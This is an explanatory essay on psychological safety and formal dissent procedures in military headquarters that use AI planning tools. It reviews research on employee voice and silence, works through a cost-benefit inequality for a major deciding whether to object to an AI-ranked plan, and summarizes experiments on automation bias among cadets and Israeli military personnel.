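# Psychological safety and dissent procedures for AI-supported military planning

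## What psychological safety is and why dissent procedures may depend on it

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as objecting or admitting a mistake. Researchers have studied it mostly in companies and hospitals. Armed forces have begun using AI to generate and compare plans, and a headquarters that does this can give its staff a dissent procedure, which is a formal rule or channel for recording disagreement before or after a decision. Psychological safety matters here because staff who expect to suffer for objecting may not use the procedure.

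Suppose an AI planning tool in a brigade headquarters has ranked three courses of action (candidate plans for the same mission). The top one sends the main force across a river by a northern bridge. The commander likes it and is already discussing timings. A major in the logistics section notices that the tool assumes the bridge can carry loaded fuel tankers. An engineer report from that morning puts the bridge's limit well below their weight, and the major suspects the tool never received it. The major might be wrong, since the report might be out of date or somebody might have already dealt with the problem. A dozen people are in the room, and the commander will have a say in the major's next evaluation. The planning form has a box for dissent, and the major has to decide what to write in it.

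### The staff, the commander and the model

A headquarters has a staff because no commander can take in everything a plan depends on. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that armies therefore divide the work among sections, each of which turns its share of the information into a judgement the commander can use. In a battlegroup, a force of roughly 600 to 1,200 troops, the staff is ten to fifteen people at folding tables, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The commander analyses the mission and sets out an intent, and the staff then develop several courses of action. The commander weighs these using staff advice and a good deal of intuition, then directs the final plan and is responsible for the outcome.

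Language models now do parts of this work. From 17 to 29 July 2026 the US Army ran a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, that included COA-GPT, a research platform that generates courses of action and helps planners compare them. Its designers want to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). An earlier trial gives some idea of the attraction. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, Richards and Arrington report, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of its solutions viable; human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. (The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution".)

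Not every unit wants AI to develop courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section its own bots and used them in a demanding exercise in April 2026. The brigade used the bots to analyse the mission and draft orders, but its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, had people develop the courses of action because he judged that language models handle three-dimensional space badly. So the major's situation is ordinary for some headquarters but still some way off for others.

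*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a generative AI system for a plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into play, but one member deferred to the system anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one remark in one game is weak evidence. Still, it illustrates the difference between noticing an error and getting a group to act on it.

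Planners may have to do a fair amount of both. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). That leaves little time to learn how each model fails, so whoever reads the output during planning will have to do some of the learning.

### Voice, silence and climate

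Organizational researchers call what the major is contemplating "voice", which means telling someone with authority about an idea, concern or disagreement when one could have kept quiet. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses "silence" to mean withholding such input, which requires having something to withhold. A logistics officer who never spotted the bridge problem is not silent in this sense, and a better mood in the room would not have produced an objection. The planning form shows the same empty box whether an officer withheld an objection or never had one.

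Researchers also distinguish speaking up to propose an improvement (promotive voice) from speaking up to say that something is wrong or harmful (prohibitive voice). The major's objection is prohibitive. Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety is more closely associated with prohibitive than with promotive voice, and Morrison's 2014 review discusses this finding. A staff that readily offers the commander ideas may therefore still keep its doubts to itself.

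This research may not carry over fully to dissent procedures. Morrison's follow-up paper, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2023), counts only informal, discretionary communication as voice. A dissent procedure is formal by design, and some versions require every section to fill in the box, so an objection made under orders may not count as voice. But an officer who has concerns can still write "no concerns" without anyone knowing. People therefore still choose whether to speak up, which is the reason to think the research applies. This is an inference from conversations to paperwork, and the paperwork might change the choice.

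Speaking-up climate is a wider idea than psychological safety. It covers what people in a unit commonly expect to happen to someone who raises a concern, including whether anyone will act on it. A Swiss questionnaire for hospital staff, which *What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers?* applies in Malaysia, splits climate into psychological safety, encouragement from the surroundings, and resignation. Resignation can silence people who feel no fear, because they expect an objection to be futile. The major, for example, may be quite sure that nobody will punish an objection and equally sure that the commander will cross the bridge anyway. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* notes that hospital staff who feel resigned withhold concerns more often.

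### From training groups to work teams

The concept came from research on change rather than dissent. In *Personal and Organizational Change Through Group Methods*, Schein and Bennis (1965) wrote about T-groups, small unstructured groups whose members met with a trained facilitator to examine how they dealt with one another. Schein and Bennis argued that people learn new behaviour only when they feel safe enough to experiment, make mistakes and show uncertainty.

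A quarter of a century later, Kahn (1990), in *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*, applied the idea to ordinary jobs. Kahn studied when counsellors at a summer camp and members of an architecture firm put themselves into their work and when they held back. Safety was one of three conditions for engagement, along with finding the work meaningful and having the energy for it. Kahn defined safety as feeling able to bring oneself into a role without suffering for it in "self-image, status, or career". The risk to career will be familiar to staff officers. Kahn also saw that people withdrew faster from conflict with superiors than from conflict with peers, which is discouraging for anyone planning to run a headquarters.

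Kahn treated psychological safety as a property of the individual. Edmondson (1999), whose definition opens this section, treated it as a property of the team in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. The change came partly from earlier work on medication errors. In one hospital team, a nurse found it natural to report a mistake to the nurse manager. In another team at the same hospital, a nurse said, "You get put on trial!" Both teams presumably had the same rules on reporting, but their members expected different consequences for reporting a mistake.

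Both definitions remain in use. Grailey, Murray and colleagues (2021) quote both in *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, a review of 62 papers, and describe professional hierarchy as a barrier. People higher up feel freer to speak, while those lower down are often the ones who see the problem. The team-level definition is more useful for a headquarters, but a headquarters contains several teams. The major's own logistics section may be psychologically safe while the commander's briefing, where the plan gets decided, is not.

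### Edmondson's 51 teams

Most later work builds on Edmondson's study of an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Edmondson first sat in on eight team meetings and conducted 17 interviews, then used what people had said to write survey questions. The survey went to 53 teams: functional departments, self-managed production and sales teams, product developers and project groups. In total, 427 members of 51 teams replied. For each team, two or three managers who received its work but did not belong to it also got a short survey, and 135 of them answered. Finally, Edmondson went back to seven teams that had scored very high or very low on learning.

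The survey measured psychological safety with seven statements, on matters such as whether the team holds mistakes against people. Edmondson first checked whether teammates' answers were similar enough to treat safety as a property of the team. They were. Team membership accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in individual answers, but almost none of the variation in how motivated people felt. The outcome was "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions.

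Teams with more psychological safety reported much more learning behaviour. Differences in safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between teams when members rated their own learning, and 35 per cent when the outside managers rated it. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because when the same people fill in both scales, their team's general mood pushes both scores in the same direction. It still needs some care, because the managers' ratings of a team's learning matched their ratings of its performance so closely that Edmondson could not treat the two as separate measures.

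Edmondson also measured team efficacy (the belief that the team can do its job), the resources a team had, and coaching by its leader. When she analysed all of these together with psychological safety, only safety still predicted learning behaviour. Safety also seemed to help performance through learning. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, safety was no longer clearly linked to the managers' ratings of team performance. If that pattern holds for a military staff, a pleasant climate in which nobody questions the plan would not improve performance.

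The interviews describe the problem most similar to the major's. Members of one product development team did not want to question the assignment management had given them because, a colleague said, they worried about "getting their hands slapped". The team spent a long time on approaches that led nowhere, developing one solution in detail before asking anyone what they thought of it.

Edmondson surveyed the teams only once, so the study cannot show whether feeling safe or speaking up came first. Safety may lead people to speak, but people may also speak, find that nothing bad happens, and feel safe as a result. Edmondson describes this loop and says the study could not test it. A good leader may also produce both. The sample was small and came from one company, and the data could not fully separate psychological safety from trust. Later research has broadly supported the associations. Frazier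 and colleagues pooled many studies in 2017 and found most of the expected links, though the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* notes that many were only moderate in strength.

The study has two more gaps as evidence about dissent procedures. Only a couple of the seven statements about learning behaviour concern disagreement or challenge; the rest cover topics such as gathering information and reviewing how the team works. Edmondson also did not compare teams that had a formal way to object with teams that had none. The study supports the view that climate and candour are associated in office-furniture teams, but it does not show what a dissent procedure would have added.

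### What psychological safety leaves in place

Edmondson defines psychological safety as confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. This is narrower than the promise of comfort that people new to the term often take it to mean, which would be a poor thing to offer soldiers or to measure. Whether the concept suits armed forces at all is a separate question.

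Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety, but trust is an expectation about how other people will act towards oneself, while psychological safety concerns how the group treats anyone who raises a problem. A major may trust the commander completely and still have watched a deputy publicly humiliate the last person who raised one.

Psychological safety is also different from niceness. Edmondson says the term does not mean constant positive feeling. A commander who tells a major "You're wrong, and here's why" and thinks no worse of the major afterwards does less harm than one who smiles but holds the disagreement against the major. Consensus may even work against safety, since members of a close-knit group can become less willing to challenge one another. If a staff agrees about everything, an inspector cannot tell from that alone whether its members feel safe or have stopped raising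 concerns.

Psychological safety also doesn't excuse anyone from accountability. The nurse who felt able to report errors said that people reported them because the stakes were high: "Mistakes are serious, because of the toxicity of the drugs". Similarly, a commander can hold the major to a high standard of staff work, overrule the objection and expect full effort on the plan that follows. But the commander can't penalize the major for objecting if the climate is to stay safe.

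### Three versions of the claim

The claim that dissent procedures depend on psychological safety can mean at least three things, each with different implications for whoever runs the headquarters. All three require a standard for whether a procedure works. A reasonable standard is that a concern somebody on the staff actually holds reaches the person deciding early enough to change the plan, and that this person considers it. A dissent form fails this standard if nobody reads the completed forms or if staff are afraid to fill it in.

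The strict version of the claim is that no dissent procedure works without a safe climate. If the whole staff expects punishment, they will leave the dissent box empty or fill it with trivia. Some health research uses similar language. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* describes psychological safety as "an important prerequisite for speaking up". But a prerequisite for speaking up is not necessarily a prerequisite for every procedure, since some might require less courage than an open challenge. A single procedure that reliably drew out real objections in a fearful headquarters would refute the strict version.

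A graded version of the claim holds that procedures work less well where psychological safety is low. This is more plausible but harder to apply, because a headquarters needs to know how much less well they work. If fear suppresses a tenth of the objections a procedure would otherwise collect, a headquarters should adopt it without delay. If fear suppresses nine-tenths, and the missing objections are those to the commander's preferred option, the procedure may do harm, because the commander will take the lack of objections as agreement.

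In the reverse version, a procedure can itself create a safe climate through Edmondson's loop. Somebody objects because the rules require it, the commander takes it well, others see this, and the next objection comes more easily. The loop can presumably run the other way too, with the whole staff learning from one punished objection that it is unsafe to object.

The graded and reverse versions can both be true, but the strict version is hard to reconcile with the reverse one, because a procedure that builds safety has to work at least a little before the safety exists. If the strict version is right, the person in charge has to establish psychological safety first and can introduce the dissent procedure later. If the graded version is right, they can work on both together, favoring procedures that lose the least effectiveness when people are afraid. If the reverse version is right, they should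 introduce the procedure now and put most of their effort into what happens to the first few people who use it.

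## What a subordinate risks and gains by objecting

If a major doubts that the northern bridge can hold loaded tankers and says so, the commander might check the bridge, or the major might get a reputation for slowing everything down. Saying nothing carries no immediate risk, but the major may then have to watch the tankers drive towards a bridge that cannot hold them.

### The choice as an inequality

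It helps to put these considerations on one scale. An officer who weighs them up will object if

pV + S > qL

where p is the chance that objecting changes the decision, V is the value of that change, S is the cost of having kept silent (a bad conscience, or blame if the concern comes out later), q is the chance of a penalty for objecting, and L is the size of that penalty. V, S and L can be in any unit as long as they share it.

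Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that p = 0.10, V = 50, S = 1, q = 0.20 and L = 40. The major's expected gain from objecting is 0.10 × 50 + 1 = 6 and the expected penalty is 0.20 × 40 = 8, so the major stays silent. If the chance of a penalty halves to 0.10, the expected penalty drops to 4 and the major speaks.

Fear enters the decision through q and L, and futility through p. In this case, the major would speak if either q fell below 0.15 or p rose above 0.14, with the other unchanged. But reducing fear does not always make up for futility. If the staff are sure that the commander has already decided, p is zero and objecting is worth only 1. Halving q still leaves an expected penalty of 4, so they stay silent.

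V has to allow for the chance that the major is wrong. Suppose changing the plan is worth 90 if the bridge really is too weak, and wastes effort valued at 10 if the engineer report is out of date. For a major who is 60 per cent sure, V is 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50, the figure used above. For one who is only 30 per cent sure, V is 20. Even after q has halved, objecting is then worth only 3 and the major keeps quiet, although a doubt of that strength is well worth a call to the engineers.

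V is also the value to the major, which may be much less than the value to the brigade. If a sound crossing is worth 500 to the brigade, a one-in-ten chance of securing it is worth 50, far more than the major's expected penalty of 8. The brigade would want the major to speak, but the major alone pays the penalty, and the soldiers on the bridge get most of the benefit. Most officers care a good deal about those soldiers, which raises V, though probably not all the way to 500. (An AI recommendation can move several of these terms at once, so the sums above are for a plan that people wrote.)

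### What people fear and what they keep back

The inequality is a simple version of an old idea, that people at work choose between actions by weighting possible outcomes by their likelihood. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) compares the decision to stay silent to this kind of reasoning, and its interviews illustrate what goes into L.

They spoke to 40 people with full-time jobs, whom they found in part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Only about half felt comfortable, generally speaking, about raising concerns where they worked. When the researchers asked why, 12 of the 40 said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten said that speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared retaliation,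 such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about the effect on somebody else. (Most people gave more than one reason.)

Formal reprisal came fourth on the list, so a rule against it, the obvious protection to include in a dissent procedure, would not address the more common fears. No regulation can stop a staff from deciding that the major is difficult to work with. Milliken and colleagues speculate that people may trust someone labeled a troublemaker less and leave that person out of discussions. Cooperation then declines, the job becomes harder to do well, and the person's career eventually suffers. In a headquarters, a logistics officer depends every day on what the intelligence and operations sections choose to share, so the major could suffer most of L even if the commander did nothing.

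The fear that objecting will harm someone else is easy to overlook. The major may know that a well-liked captain forgot to load the engineer report into the planning tool. In that case L includes the captain's embarrassment, which a promise to protect the major does not reduce.

Fifteen of the 40 felt unable to raise concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about problems with how the organization worked, and nine about company policies or decisions they disagreed with. An objection to the commander's preferred option fits the last group, but a commander who has argued for that option all morning may well hear it as a remark about competence, and the major will know this.

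Some people based their estimate of q on their own experience, and others on what they had seen happen to colleagues. One woman in advertising had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns". Thirteen people put their silence down partly to being junior or new, and Milliken and colleagues suggest that such people expect penalties to be more likely because they have less power. The researchers also point out that frightened people recall frightening things more readily and so may overestimate the danger. If so, an officer's estimate of q is partly a product of fear and can stay high for some time after the real risk has fallen.

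Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed their colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as unable to mention it. The inequality suggests one reason a widely known flaw might go unreported. If the major thinks the engineer or the transport officer will probably speak, the major's own objection adds little, and p should count only what it adds. The others in the room can reason the same way, so everyone may stay silent.

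The 40 participants were fairly young civilians in business, recalling past events. They could resign, as some people in their stories did, but an officer in the field can't leave before the river crossing, which might make L larger for the officer. V may be larger too, though, because few people in advertising have to consider whether tanker crews will drown.

### Whether people calculate at all

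The main objection to the inequality is that people don't calculate whether to object. The major has perhaps a minute before the briefing moves on, and few people multiply probabilities in that time. They may just feel that this isn't the moment to speak up.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies that support this objection. An implicit voice theory is a belief that a person takes for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first study, Detert and Edmondson interviewed people in a large corporation and concluded that such beliefs made them reluctant to speak, even to offer suggestions that would plainly help the company. The second was a survey to test whether the same beliefs were more widespread. In the third and fourth, they developed questionnaire measures of five of the beliefs, checked that these were distinct from related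 concepts, and found that they helped predict silence at work beyond what other known factors could explain.

Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* gives sample statements for the beliefs, and they fit a planning staff well. The first is that whoever helped create something will take offence if others suggest changing it. A commander who has adopted a favourite course of action has, in effect, helped create it. The second is that one shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and the major has one engineer report and no alternative crossing. The third is that speaking up in front of people even higher in the organization makes one's boss look bad, so a visitor from division headquarters would make objecting harder. The fourth is that one shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of the group without warning, which an objection at a briefing could do. Only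 the fifth, that speaking up harms one's career, resembles the qL of the inequality.

The other four beliefs are closer to manners. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An officer who feels this may truthfully report not fearing the commander. Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012) describes the beliefs as ones employees absorb from dealing with authority over time. If so, the major may be obeying a rule that made sense under a previous commander, or even under a schoolteacher.

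This is a particular problem for dissent procedures. *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’* cites Detert and Edmondson for the point that employees typically rely on these private beliefs, not on formal systems, when deciding whether to speak. If so, a headquarters could introduce a fair procedure, reduce the true q almost to zero, and see very little change for months, because subordinates would still be acting on their private beliefs.

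These beliefs probably exist and are common, but how much they change what people do is less certain. In a later test, Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found that most of the beliefs predicted how much people said they spoke up, but few predicted how much their supervisors said they did. As with Edmondson's survey, the link may look stronger when the same people answer both sets of questions. Supervisors' reports are also unreliable, since supervisors can't see what someone chose not to tell them.

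The inequality still describes whether objecting is worthwhile for an officer, which whoever runs the headquarters needs to know. Implicit beliefs such as "don't embarrass the boss in public" help explain why an officer might keep quiet even when it is. Such a rule is plausibly an old calculation that people stopped checking, and it is roughly right only where bosses do punish embarrassment. These beliefs also suggest that timing and setting matter more than the inequality implies, so the same major with the same q might have readily mentioned the bridge in the corridor.

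### More voice does not have to mean less silence

The inequality also wrongly treats voice and silence as a single either/or choice. This is accurate for one concern at one moment, since the major either mentions the bridge or doesn't, but not for a month of planning. In that time, the major might raise a dozen concerns about fuel forms and vehicle spares and still withhold the one about the commander's preferred option.

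Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled 162 papers and found that how much people speak up (voice) is only weakly related to how much they withhold (silence). The correlation was −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites. They trace the two behaviours to separate motivational systems, one for pursuing rewards and one for avoiding threats. Perceived impact, or whether speaking up seems likely to change anything, accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in voice that their analysis could explain, and psychological safety accounted for 28 per cent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 per cent of the explained variation and impact for 11 per cent.

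The gap is large, although these are only shares of the explained variation, and people also differ for reasons that neither factor captures. A commander who raises p by visibly acting on suggestions should hear more from the staff, but most of it may be what was already safe to say. To hear what people are holding back, the commander would have to reduce q or L. A headquarters that counts completed dissent forms could therefore report a steady rise while staff still withhold the most important objections.

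This is in slight tension with Liang and colleagues' finding that safety is tied more closely to prohibitive voice (warnings) than to promotive voice (suggestions). Sherf and colleagues argue that even prohibitive voice is an act of pursuit, in which somebody accepts a personal risk to protect the group. The two findings can both hold, since safety might matter more for warnings than for suggestions but matter less for both than the belief that someone will act.

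In a second study, Sherf and colleagues followed employees for six months. As expected, psychological safety and perceived impact predicted later silence and voice, but people who spoke up more did not go on to feel safer or feel that they had more impact. This is evidence against the hope that a dissent procedure might create a safe climate just by getting people to speak up. It is weaker evidence against the idea that safety grows when a commander responds well to the first few objectors, because the employees' bosses presumably responded in different ways, and the good and bad experiences may have cancelled out.

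Evidence also suggests that S is larger than the token 1 used in the worked case. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with almost 35,000 participants, found that people who withheld more and spoke up less were more burnt out, with a correlation of 0.36. Sherf and colleagues also found that burnout is much more strongly associated with silence than with a lack of voice. The causation could run either way, since exhausted people may stop bothering to object. If S were 3, the two sides of the worked case would be equal. But burnout builds up over months, and the major in the briefing is unlikely to be thinking about it.

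Speaking up has a downside even when nobody punishes it. According to an account of Morrison's 2023 review on Psych Safety, a website that summarizes research in this field, prohibitive voice makes the speaker more anxious, whereas promotive voice brings some pride. Because the anxiety is certain, or nearly so, q does not scale it down. A more accurate inequality would subtract it from the left-hand side, where it could easily cancel S.

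### Whether the feared penalty is real

An imagined penalty silences people as effectively as a real one, but the remedies are different. If officers overestimate q, the commander can correct their estimate by showing them what happens to people who object. If their estimate is about right, reassuring them would lead them into trouble, so the commander has to change the consequences first.

People who speak up get much better performance ratings without, as far as anyone can tell, doing measurably better work. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Thomas and colleagues in which voice had a correlation of 0.59 with subjective ratings of performance, a very strong association for this field. Its correlation with objective measures of the same person's performance was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, though very few studies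 had such measures. Some bosses may be rewarding helpfulness. A boss who already likes someone may also remember that person as both a good performer and a valuable contributor, in which case the 0.59 correlation is weak evidence that speaking up improves ratings.

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides who speaks. In three laboratory studies published in 2012, Whiting and colleagues varied the speaker, the message and the setting, and found that at least one feature of each affected how highly people rated the speaker's performance. The factors tested included the speaker's expertise, whether the message came with a solution, and how early it came. Burris and colleagues count these studies among the evidence that supervisors reward voice. If offering a solution does improve the reception, there is some basis for the belief that people shouldn't raise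 a problem without one. It is still a poor rule for a staff, because an engineer who knows that a bridge is too weak may not know where else to cross.

Other studies found a penalty for speaking up. In *What Do Proactive People Do?*, Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) collected data over two years from 180 full-time employees and their supervisors. Three of the four enterprising behaviors they studied (innovating, learning the politics of the organization and taking charge of one's career) went with faster salary growth and more promotions. The fourth, voice, meaning speaking up at work, went with slower progress. This is weaker evidence of a penalty than it looks, because the study measured voice at the end of the two years, after the raises and promotions it was compared with. Missing out on promotions may equally have led people to speak up.

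Burris (2012), in *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, is more useful to a headquarters because it separates two kinds of voice. Challenging voice aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice aims to defend them. Burris studied 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who rated them, then ran two experiments. In all three studies, superiors rated those who challenged as worse performers than those who supported, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. Judgements of how loyal and how threatening the speaker seemed helped to explain the difference. Because Burris used experiments as well as field data, the objection to the study by Seibert and colleagues applies less strongly here.

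Objecting to the preferred option is a very clear case of challenging voice. Officers who object risk being compared with a colleague, because somebody else in the room is usually explaining why the option is excellent. A major who objects can lose out without being punished in the ordinary sense, if the commander comes away with a slightly better opinion of the operations officer who supported the option and remembers it when ranking the two of them.

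### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different kinds of voice. Burris and colleagues, for example, use "voice" to mean promotive voice. The major can learn little about the consequences of saying "this plan will fail" from a strong association between offering ideas and getting good ratings. MacMillan (2020) argues that understanding the consequences of speaking up requires separating the two forms, and cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine as part of the support. MacMillan adds that a listener can take either form as a challenge. A suggestion to use the southern bridge is promotive in form, but the commander will notice the implied criticism of the northern one.

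How often a subordinate objects also matters. Huang and colleagues (2018) found that managers' reactions did not rise or fall in proportion to how often an employee spoke up, and that the employee's relationship with the manager made a difference. Studies that fit a straight line through such data can get opposite results depending on how often their participants spoke up. For the inequality, this means that q can change from one objection to the next. An officer with limited goodwill might sensibly object about the bridge and stay silent about the vehicle spares, which leaves someone else to deal with the spares problem.

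A good relationship with the boss may not lower q, though many commanders believe it does. In University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*, Hurst, who worked on the study, says that employees who felt close to their leader did not raise more challenging concerns, and that leaders were not more receptive to people they felt close to. The researchers had expected both. A close relationship gives the subordinate more goodwill from the boss but also more to lose. Of the 40 people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 11 had kept quiet for fear of damaging a relationship.

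The evidence suggests that bosses often reward suggestions and often mark people down for challenges, by an amount that depends on the boss, the speaker and how the speaker goes about it. No study in this literature has estimated q, the chance that a particular objection brings a penalty. The studies report average differences in ratings, which combine how often bosses react badly with how badly they react. They also do not cover formal complaints, where the stakes may be higher. Estimating q for a particular headquarters would require data from that headquarters.

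### Cadets at West Point

Most of this evidence comes from civilian companies and from bosses. In *The Social Consequences of Voice*, McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied how peers reacted when future army officers spoke up. They surveyed all 36 West Point teams in the Sandhurst military skills competition at the US Military Academy three months before the event, ten days before it and straight after it. Of 324 eligible cadets, 174 completed all three surveys.

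The cadets reported how often they offered ideas (promotive voice) and raised concerns about harmful practices (prohibitive voice), and they rated each teammate's status. After the competition, they ranked their teammates as future team leaders. Cadets who reported offering more ideas had higher status (a coefficient of 0.17, clearly significant), and those with higher status tended to be ranked higher as future leaders. The link between raising concerns and status had a coefficient of 0.10 and fell just short of significance (p = .07).

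So raising concerns did not measurably harm the cadets' standing among their peers, and improved it little or not at all. The study does not prove a difference between the two kinds of voice. Both estimates are positive, and they may be too close together to distinguish with a sample of 174. But the absence of a measurable penalty is encouraging, given how many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared getting a bad name among their coworkers.

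Men benefited from offering ideas, with a slope of 0.47, while the slope for women was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. McClean and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 196 adults heard a member of an insurance sales team, called either Eric or Erica, propose a new sales script or ask to drop the current one. Eric got higher status ratings than Erica for the same proposal (3.95 against 3.58), but not for asking to drop the script. The researchers suggest that people see assertive, forward-looking behaviour as more fitting in men, but they did not measure this. They found no sign that women lost status by speaking up. Two officers in a headquarters might therefore face the same q and still have different reasons to speak, because only one of them can expect credit. The inequality omits this credit and should probably include it, at least for suggestions.

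The West Point study is a limited guide to the major's position, because cadets on a competition team don't write each other's evaluations and nobody recorded what they said. The researchers controlled for psychological safety, using Edmondson's seven statements, but did not test whether a safer team rewards people more for speaking up, which is what a headquarters would most want to know.

### Who hears the objection

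The remaining term, p, depends heavily on whom the officer tells. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) used data on 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when people spoke up more to the unit's own leader, whether they were that leader's subordinates or worked elsewhere. Units did worse when people mostly raised their concerns with co-workers who had little power to act. Burris and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to individuals, studying sales staff at an American insurance company and a second sample from several industries. They found that the effect of speaking up on the speaker depends on whether the listener is a boss or a peer, and on how competent the listener is.

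In a headquarters, the person most able to change the plan is also the person most able to punish an objector. Suppose the major tells a friend in the engineer section, where the chance of changing the plan (p) and the chance of a penalty (q) are both 0.01. Keeping the other values from the worked case, the major gains 0.01 × 50 + 1 = 1.5 and risks 0.4, so the major talks. With the commander, the major would gain 6 and risk 8, so the major stays silent. The inequality therefore predicts that staff will discuss the weak bridge at dinner but not mention it at the briefing, which is much like what the 26 people who thought their colleagues shared their silence described. It also suggests looking for a listener in between. If the chief of staff has a 0.08 chance of getting the plan changed and the chance of a penalty is also 0.08, objecting is worth 5 against an expected penalty of 3.2, so the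 major has a reason to raise the problem with the chief of staff.

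## How an AI recommendation changes the cost of objecting

The major's calculations so far were for a plan that people wrote. Now suppose an AI planning tool ranks the northern bridge first, and two officers read its output and leave the dissent box blank. One believes the output because the tool has performed well this week, and thinks an engineer report that contradicts it is probably out of date. The other thinks the tool is wrong about the bridge but keeps quiet because the commander likes the answer.

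The first officer needs to learn where the tool fails or see the data behind its ranking. The second officer already knows what is wrong and needs a reason to think that saying so is safe and worth the trouble. Only the second officer is silent as voice researchers use the term, and only that kind of silence depends on the climate for speaking up.

It is hard for an observer to tell whether a planner who defers to an AI recommendation believes it or is afraid to object. The player in the Army War College game who said that the machine had okayed the plan may have believed it was right, or may have wanted to avoid an argument. Some sincere belief may well start as fear, because a planner with doubts is more comfortable deciding that the tool is probably right than sitting through a briefing knowing that the bridge is too weak.

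Experiments on AI advice mostly measure whether people believe it. Researchers give people a task and a recommendation, then record who follows the recommendation. They look for automation bias (accepting a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it) and algorithm aversion (rejecting it despite reasons to accept it). Two recent experiments used this method with military participants.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

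*What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft obscured and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they gave a first answer and then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

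Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These seem to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When they analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, and controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. In both analyses, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public.

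Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice is doubtful, because they counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it. The cadet figures rest on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with advice in 44 per cent of them, or about 519). The count therefore appears to include cadets who already had the right answer. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, so such cases could make up most of the count. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

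There was no clear difference in how often the cadets changed their answers with an AI adviser (6.5 per cent of rounds) and with a human analyst (6.1 per cent). They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not. That is sensible, but in a headquarters somebody has to tell the staff how good the tool is. If the commander vouches for it enthusiastically, staff officers may come to believe in it too, and those who do will have no doubts to report.

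The cadets' training might explain their lower rate of automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two groups answered three years apart, and the cadets were already better at the task. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who received a very small amount of course credit.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The second study is closer to real work. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, then tested how it affected decisions. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

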